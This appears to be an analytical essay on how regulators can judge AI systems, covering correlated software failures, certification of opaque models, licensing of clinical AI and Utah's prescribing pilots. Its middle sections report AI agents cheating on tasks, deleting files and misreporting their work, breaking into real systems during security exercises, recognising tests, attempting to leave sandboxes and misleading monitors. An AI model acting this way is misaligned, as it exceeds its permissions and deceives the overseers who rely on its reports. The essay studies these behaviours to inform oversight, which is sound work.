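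The self-driving fleet would have a 96% chance of getting through its first year without a crash. After such a year, someone who treated its 3.65 million car-days as independent trials would calculate an upper bound of 0.8 crashes per million car-days. The true average is 100 per million, about 120 times as high. The bound is too low because the year contained only 365 trials for the shared fault, however many cars were on the road.

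Real shared failures are usually milder. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city. An event like this barely changes per-mile injury rates, though it could block ambulances across a city at once.

One remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of the software, which then vote on the output. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. They calculated that the chance of the vote going wrong in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if they don't.

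Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Two AI models trained on similar data could easily have the same problem, so a regulator should not multiply their error rates together without evidence that they fail on different cases.

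One advantage of shared software is that a repair can reach every copy overnight, whereas human drivers each have to learn separately. A bad update can spread just as quickly, so it makes sense to install each version on a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe research by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to plan such a rollout, with evidence from early safe driving supporting each later stage.

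### Certifying limits on opaque models

Regulators often cannot inspect a commercial model's internals. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying a limit on the model's failure rate without that access. A regulator would first publish an acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. A statistical test would then have to show that the system's failure rate was below the published limit.

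Their main example is a braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test has four steps:

1. Testers choose random pedestrian images that the model classifies correctly.
2. They make many slightly disturbed copies of each image and record the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
3. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the testers use the curve to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error.
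4. They average the estimates and add a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The proposal requires the regulator to state openly how much risk is acceptable, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test after an update. On networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1% of the true figure and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

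But Levy and Perl set the braking system's limit at one failure per billion hours, and their method cannot realistically show that a system meets it. At 99% confidence, the Hoeffding margin for n images is √(2.3/n). A margin of 1% requires about 23,000 images. A margin of one in a billion requires 2.3 billion billion images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. The example also compares a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera may take tens of thousands of images in an hour.

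Fitting a bell curve to the scores does not solve the problem, because testers can check the fit only against the scores they have and must assume it also holds for the rare ones that matter. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies only about three away. Levy and Perl report that scores from language models often fail the check when the disturbance is a typing error. They suggest narrowing the conditions until the scores fit, but the certificate would then cover conditions chosen to fit the curve, which might not be the ones drivers face.

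The test also leaves out pedestrians whom the model misses even in a perfect image, because it starts with those the model recognises. A braking system could pass while failing to detect people in wheelchairs, if it recognised everyone else reliably. Levy and Perl themselves acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range.

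The method is more useful for modest limits, such as a 2% error rate for a program whose mistakes another safeguard will catch. It could also provide good evidence for barring a system. If a braking model misses 5% of pedestrians when the lens is lightly scratched, 23,000 images are more than enough to show that it is not ready.

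## Evidence that a system may not act as intended

A braking model that misses pedestrians because its camera lens is scratched is unable to do its job. Other systems can do the job but sometimes exceed their authority, cheat on the task or misreport what they did. "Misbehaviour" here means conduct of this second kind, whatever its cause, and does not imply that the system wants anything.

A more capable system can also misbehave more, so a regulator that tests only ability may prefer the worse-behaved system. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, 2026), describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and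 it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

### What an average error rate hides

Suppose two heparin programs each propose 20 wrong doses per 1,000. The first program's errors are all miscalculations, and a pharmacist who checks each dose against the patient's record catches 18 of them. The second program miscalculates ten doses. For the other ten, a blood test is missing, so the program invents a result, enters it in the record and bases the dose on it. The pharmacist catches nine of the miscalculations but only one of the doses based on invented results, because those doses are consistent with the record. Both programs have the same error rate, but ten wrong doses from the second reach patients, compared with two from the first.

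An average also doesn't show where the misbehaviour occurs. A model that cheats in 4% of runs across 25 scenarios might cheat occasionally in all of them, or every time in one and never in the others. If that one scenario resembles the job, the average doesn't indicate how often the model would cheat in that job.

Cheating can make a system look more capable than it is. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Cheating included looking up published solutions online.

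### Behavioural tests

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models an average cheating rate over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that testers repeat each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

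OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faces the same 25 scenarios, so the tasks are unlikely to explain a difference that large. But the rates apply only to those scenarios, and they depend on what the testers count as cheating and how well they detect it.

Cheating is hard to detect. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to read each run, and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. The US standards agency NIST presents its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one set of security tests, whereas Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. The two audits covered different models and counted different things, so a regulator cannot use either number as a general rate.

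### Incidents with real victims

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that released versions have.

The misbehaviour differed between models. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise it could not complete, but another configuration error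 prevented it from doing so, and it then attacked an outsider.

Incidents prove that a failure can happen outside a simulation, but they are poor evidence of how often it will happen. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. That is a rate for security exercises with the safeguards off, and nobody can convert it into a rate for hospital wards. It also shows that a system can cause serious harm even when its average performance is excellent.

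Public reports are harder still to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents and rates 121 of them severe. The reports are unverified, and without knowing how much people used each system, a regulator cannot tell whether a system has many reports because it is dangerous or because it is popular. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a nonprofit evaluator, is more useful because it is more detailed. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 cases, but it did not effectively disable monitors or erase the logs in any of them. A hospital with routine monitoring could therefore have caught all 25 cases.

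The first explanation of an incident may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It regretted inferring Claude's beliefs from its statements.

### Experiments on the transcripts and the model's internals

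Anthropic reached its later view partly by editing the records of the incidents and rerunning the models from chosen points. At one point, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5's output stated that it was real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real made it abandon that route.

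Opus 4.7's behavior depended instead on whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in 69% of reruns. That fell to 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator forbade it. Clear notices might therefore be enough for a system like Opus 4.7, but they would be a weak safeguard against one like Mythos 5.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools translates that activity into written explanations, and these gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure of its simulation story than it claimed. Such tools could in principle reveal a tendency that no test has triggered. But they can currently produce false explanations, and Anthropic gave their output less weight than the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

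Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when questioned normally and 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note. If a hospital relied on such a system to disclose mistakes it had made, the hospital would get different accounts depending on who the system expected to read them. An accurate reading of the model's internals during a security exercise would not establish how often it would falsify a blood test either.

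### From software tasks to hospitals and control rooms

Barring a system because it cheats on low-stakes tasks requires the inference that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings, which Cawley (2026) quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experimental evidence supports this inference. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

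Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat. In a simulation of a serious cyberattack, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to worse conduct in a different task.

But both experiments involved only computing tasks, and even within computing, one kind of misbehaviour can be a poor predictor of another. Anthropic tested the same eight models in two simulations. One was a security exercise with no permitted solution, and the other was ordinary technical work that the model could not finish without leaving its "sandbox", the closed environment it was meant to stay in.

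| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The correlation between the columns is only about 0.2, and it turns slightly negative without Mythos 5. Eight models are too few to establish whether the columns are related, and Anthropic itself doubts that the tests rank models precisely. Still, Mythos 5.1's perfect sandbox record did not predict its conduct in the security exercise.

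Whether misbehaviour carries over to a hospital depends largely on what the system can do there and what its operators reward. Cheating rates for software agents are almost irrelevant to a program that receives a weight and a blood result and returns a dose, because it has no files to delete or report to falsify. They are more relevant to an agent that can edit records and order tests. If the hospital judges that agent by the share of patients in the target clotting range, the agent could improve its score by recording the wrong result or leaving difficult patients out of the count. Likewise, a control-room agent told to reduce the number of active alarms could silence them instead of fixing the faults.

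American courts face a similar problem with people. They generally do not let a prosecutor argue that a defendant who stole before probably stole this time, partly because juries may give past misconduct too much weight. Unlike a court, a regulator can put the same system in a realistic simulation of the role and see what it does.

Until tests in hospital-like settings are available, evidence from software tests can still justify caution. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 4% chance that an agent would falsify hospital records, and it refuses any system above 5%. Suppose also that 60% of agents that would falsify records cheat on software tests, compared with 20% of agents that would not. If this agent cheats, the chance rises to about 11%, and the regulator should refuse it for now. If it does not cheat, the chance falls to 2%. But if cheating on software tests were equally common in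 both groups, the result would not change the regulator's estimate. Only tests in hospital-like settings can show how much the two rates differ.

### The spread between models

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, which makes it hard to defend barring all AI agents because of cheating. On this evidence, such a bar would probably fail the *Criswell* test for excluding a whole class, because the models differ so widely and Gray Swan has already assessed 20 of them individually. The developer is also a poor proxy for a model's cheating rate, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

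A defender of the bar could reply that every model cheats sometimes. The AI Security Institute found that all five models it examined cheated in security tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When questioned afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. Even a low rate may be too high. If a rate of 0.8% carried over to a hospital agent completing 1,000 tasks a day, the agent would cheat about eight times a day.

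That reply supports a strict limit more than a categorical bar. A regulator could set the limit at one serious violation in 10,000 tasks and refuse every current model that exceeded it, while leaving the role open to later models that met it. The better argument for excluding the whole class is that nobody can trust a good test result.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

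Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But they also found that models acted covertly less often when aware of being tested, so the figures may overstate the training's effect.

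By the rule of three, 300 clean tests normally put the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour at 1%. If the system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only about 30 tests count as evidence, and the bound rises to 10%. In general, if a system recognises a share r of n tests, the bound is 3/(n(1 − r)). Testers rarely know r, because a system can recognise a test without saying so.

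GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, at 0.8%. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A regulator should therefore not treat 0.8% as its cheating rate in real work, although these findings do not prove that it behaved well on the tracker because it recognised the scenarios.

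Recognising a test can also make results look worse. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had said that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right, so it might have behaved better in a real situation. But Mythos 5 had mistakenly said much the same about the real internet. A hospital needs a system that acts safely even when it thinks the patients aren't real, because the system may be wrong.

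One remedy is to test the system on material from real work. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour by simulating deployment on its own staff's coding traffic (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A hospital could similarly run an agent on live cases without carrying out its orders. If the agent cheated much more on those cases than in the laboratory, the clean laboratory result would lose most of its value as evidence.

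### What would strengthen the case for a bar

The first requirement is replication, because a few incidents may reflect unusual circumstances. When Anthropic repeated its simulated security exercise 150 times per model, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports similar conduct by OpenAI's model, which misbehaved more often than two of the company's earlier models. Together, these results are a fairly good reason to keep such agents out of unsupervised security exercises connected to the internet, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of hospitals.

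For a hospital, the tests would have to resemble the work, including situations where no permitted action completes the task. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the danger partly because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the setting was real. Testers could withhold a blood result from a dosing agent, ask for a decision anyway, and record whether the agent stops and reports the problem or invents a number. The test should also last as long as a shift, because a reminder of the agent's limits can lose its effect as the agent works. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when such a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

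Knowing the cause of a problem would help to decide how wide a bar should be. Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It later trained another version from the same half-trained model, with more of these exercises. That version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. The evidence supports excluding one company's model if that company's training choice largely explains the problem, but it would support a wider bar if the cause were something every developer does, such as training models on automatically scored tasks.

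The case for barring a system is stronger if reasonable fixes fail. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and threatened them with failure, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. But eight of the 22 models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models worse. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they had seen. One of Anthropic's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

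Other fixes have worked better. Mythos 5.1 made no attempt to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's tests, and the monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably catch such attempts. A regulator that bars agents because of the 2026 incidents should therefore repeat the tests on each new generation, with the new safeguards switched on. It should end the ban for any agent that passes tests it is unlikely to have recognised as tests.

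## Individual licensing of AI in health care

A regulator that lifts a ban one system at a time needs a procedure for testing and monitoring each system. Medicine already has one for doctors, who pass examinations, work under supervision, practise within a defined field, renew their licences and can lose them. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) proposed licensing clinical AI in much the same way.

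The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently treats clinical AI as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying spots on a lung scan. Bressman (2026) pointed out in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative model. Such a model can interpret a blood test, suggest a drug and answer the patient's questions in one conversation. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third supply add-ons, so it is unclear who is responsible for the whole system.

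### Licensing software like a doctor

Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the proposal adapts each part of a doctor's licence:

| | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Medical degree, national examinations and supervised training | Tests of each skill, then a supervised pilot at an accredited centre |
| Scope | Approved services and patients | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
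| Local permission | The hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform | The hospital's AI committee decides which licensed functions to use, and can switch the system off |
| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of the licence | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or loss of the licence |

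The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes in higher-risk functions. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy in lower-risk work. This could give developers a reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge, since the clinician would then be liable for the software's errors.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a more specific version in *JAMA* in April 2026. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialist examinations. Bergman told Penn LDI that the system would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its work. A successful system would get a licence for one setting, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would certify systems, and its decisions would bind the states.

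The median is a higher standard than doctors have to meet. A human candidate only has to pass, and about half of candidates score below the median on each part.

Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI there might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The clinic would still need doctors, probably remote, to review cases and sign prescriptions. A licence this narrow would relieve the shortage less than Bergman hopes, although it could widen as evidence came in.

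### What an examination can predict

Examination scores predict doctors' performance to some extent. *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes of Patient Care* (Norcini et al., 2024) examined nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with about 5% lower odds that the patient died. But all those doctors had also been through medical school and years of supervised work, so the study can't show what a high score means for a candidate, such as an AI system, that has done neither.

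A model may have seen an examination's questions during training. Suppose its training data include 60% of the questions, and it answers all of those correctly but only half of the rest. It scores 80%, but would score 50% on an examination with only new questions. Writing new questions helps, but a new question about a familiar case may still test little more than recall.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) looked for this weakness by replacing the correct answer in 68 multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. Some of that drop may only mean that the altered questions were harder, since doctors might hesitate over such an answer too.

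A model's abilities can also be more uneven than a person's. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Users left out important details, and the models did not reliably ask for them. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a written examination would not show whether they do.

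Examiners also take common sense for granted. For example, no medical examination tests whether a candidate would notice from the label that a drug was prescribed for a dog. Vets prescribe fluoxetine, a common human antidepressant, for anxious dogs, and the label may carry the owner's surname. A prescription-renewal program that receives a photograph of such a bottle might mistake it for the owner's own prescription.

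Failing an exam can still justify refusing a system, but exams now exclude few systems because leading models outscore most human candidates. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark" and that evaluators should test for problems such as invented facts, flattery and unpredictable answers. Bergman's team endorses Bressman's general approach, but the team's median rule relies on the kind of test that Bressman distrusts.

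Utah could test whether an examination predicts how well AI systems perform in pilots. The state has about 40 new pilot proposals, according to *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to its medical board. If every proposed system took the same examination first, officials could check whether those with higher scores made fewer mistakes under supervision.

Hospitals would still have to test a licensed system on their own patients. Bergman cites a sepsis-warning model sold by Epic, a medical-records company. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital, although the company's figures looked good.

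### The therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois and Nevada chose the opposite approach in 2025. No AI therapist can earn a licence in either state, however well it performs.

Illinois bars AI from therapeutic decisions and conversations, and also prohibits licensed therapists from using it to detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a therapist reviews and approves it. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health*. The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* notes that the Act's definition of AI is broad enough to cover very simple programs. A therapist could not use even a basic tool to search session transcripts for signs of worsening depression.

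The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. An app's developer could therefore stop calling it a therapist and perhaps change little else.

Nevada's law, enacted two months before the Illinois Act, prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Fines can reach $15,000. Clinicians may use AI for administrative work, and the law exempts self-help products on much the same terms as Illinois does. The law also bars state schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists.

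In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the University of Illinois law professor explained that legislators were concerned about companies marketing chatbots as therapists when nobody had checked how they were trained or whether they worked. She also mentioned a chatbot that advised a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine. The lack of checks is a good reason to require an examination, but it does not show that every system would fail one.

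#### What the studies tested

Two studies that were public before Illinois acted seem to conflict. In *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), some of them at Stanford, tested general chatbots and commercial therapy bots. They found that models expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. The researchers also sent messages that a therapist should recognise as signs of danger. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and some bots answered with bridge heights.

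*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth. Participants who used it improved considerably more than those on a waiting list. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) made a tougher comparison, between a chatbot called Friend and human therapists in Ukraine.

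| | Moore and colleagues | Heinz and colleagues | Spytska |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | General chatbots and commercial therapy bots | One purpose-built chatbot | One purpose-built chatbot |
| Participants | No patients, only scripted messages | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders | 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones |
| Comparison | 16 therapists | Waiting list | Regular sessions with a therapist |
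| Main result | Therapy bots replied appropriately less than 60% of the time, therapists 93% | Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks, against 2.6 on the waiting list | Anxiety fell by 30–35% with the chatbot and 45–50% with a therapist |

These results are compatible because Moore and colleagues looked for dangerous replies from products that anyone could use, while Heinz and colleagues measured average improvement with a system that staff monitored. The Therabot trial also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous.

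Comparing Therabot with a waiting list makes it look better than comparing it with therapists would, because some of the benefit may have come from simply receiving attention. But for someone who cannot get a therapist, a waiting list is close to the real alternative. Spytska's trial, by contrast, had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how much either group would have improved anyway.

In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 28 times for 106 users, 15 times out of concern for a participant's safety and 13 times to correct the chatbot, for instance when it gave medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot but weak evidence for an unsupervised one.

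Illinois also bans supervised AI therapy, even if a therapist reads every message. The study of commercial bots gives legislators a good reason to keep untested products off the market, but much less reason to prohibit a clinic from offering supervised treatment like that in the Therabot trial.

#### Effects of the bans

Gerke said in September 2025 that some apps had already withdrawn from Illinois, although the maximum fine might not deter a large company. People there can still discuss their problems with ChatGPT, which is not marketed as a therapist. The ban probably helped users of withdrawn apps who then found a therapist, but it might have moved those who switched to a general chatbot to something less suitable. Anyone who defends the ban by its results should want a survey of former users, which would be cheap.

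Other states have passed narrower laws. Utah's law of March 2025 requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits how they use clients' data. In October 2025 California prohibited AI developers from implying that their products are licensed health professionals. These laws address deception, which is easier to prove than bad therapy. They do little to protect someone who knows that the therapist is a machine and gets dangerous advice from it.

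### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilot programmes already include much of what a practitioner's licence would require, such as supervised practice and a limited scope. Officials list physician-style licensing among their long-term options. The FDA would evaluate a system's training, and the state would monitor a "digital residency".

In Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, a patient verifies their identity and photographs an old pill bottle or label. The software looks for a newer prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then approves a renewal of up to 90 days or refers the case to a doctor.

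Under the original agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would review every decision afterwards. Doctors would then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no pass marks. It also cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors include Doctronic's two founders. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. However, deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from spotting that a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

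The pilot's legal position is also unsettled. Utah waived its own prescribing rules, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But a state cannot waive federal law, and Gerke asks in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) whether such products are medical devices that need the FDA's permission.

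#### Doctronic's results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results (TechTarget's example). A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors supported renewal 97% of the time.

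The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor. Second doctors reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have supported only about 86% of all renewals.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information its software had gathered. They could notice when the software had failed to ask a question, but not when a patient had given a misleading answer. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The state also reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

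The software seems to err on the side of caution. Doctors thought 31% of its referrals for clinical reasons were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might allow automatic renewal of up to another 9% of all requests. The tuned version should go back to full review, because these are the borderline cases and the record so far comes from a system that declined to renew them.

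Another pilot, run by the psychiatric company Legion Health, has explicit pass marks. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's figures would have met the 98% requirement.

A pass mark of 98% allows four disagreements in 250 cases. If doctors would disagree with 3% of a system's decisions in the long run, it would still pass about 13% of the time, compared with about 89% if they would disagree with 1%. The test therefore distinguishes fairly well between those two systems.

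But the right pass mark depends on how often doctors agree with each other. If two doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, a human doctor in the software's place would almost certainly fail. Utah could solve this by mixing doctors' decisions with the software's and hiding which is which. Reviewers could then judge both by the same standard.

#### What 100 or 500 acne patients can show

Nolla Health's pilot covers first prescriptions for adults with non-severe acne. The software uses photographs of the face and answers to set questions to choose from approved topical treatments. It cannot prescribe tablets or invent a treatment.

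For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a sample each week. The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's earlier recommendations. At that rate, doctors might dispute up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. That would be a minor problem if the disputed prescriptions were for slightly weak gels, but a reason to stop if they were for creams that are unsafe in pregnancy.

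If doctors find no dangerous prescriptions among 100 patients, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at 3%. After 500 clean cases it falls to 0.6%. The chance of seeing even one dangerous error depends on how common such errors are:

| True rate of dangerous errors | Nolla's first 100 patients | Nolla's 500-patient stage | Doctronic's first 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
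| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 12% |

These figures assume that the doctor recognises every error and that all patients face the same risk, although some face much greater danger. If 2% of Nolla's patients are pregnant, the 500-patient stage will include about ten of them. Even if the software makes no errors in those ten cases, it could still give an unsafe cream to as many as a quarter of pregnant patients. Testers could check for this by submitting a few hundred made-up cases of pregnant patients before the pilot moves to the next stage.

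Small samples are acceptable for acne because a bad choice usually causes no more than a rash, and the daily reviewer can reverse it. They are much less acceptable for Doctronic, whose original list of about 190 drugs included apixaban, a blood thinner. Its first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. Even a perfect result would have provided almost no evidence about apixaban, so Utah had good reason to count each group of medications separately, as it later decided to do.

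The final stage also reduces human review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, complained to Utah's AI office that review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. If an update made the software choose badly for 5% of patients, a doctor who checked 20 prescriptions that week would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad choice. Returning to full review after every update would probably reveal the problem within days.

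Doctronic's plans for its second stage are unclear. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the original agreement required a doctor to review all 1,000 renewals. If two of those renewals were dangerous, a full review could catch both, but a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time.

### Protecting existing professions

Doctors have opposed Utah's programme, and their motives are open to question because the software competes with them. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately and complained that the state had not consulted the board. It argued that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's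 *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot, finding that it was "operating safely at the standard of care". In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve doctors' oversight.

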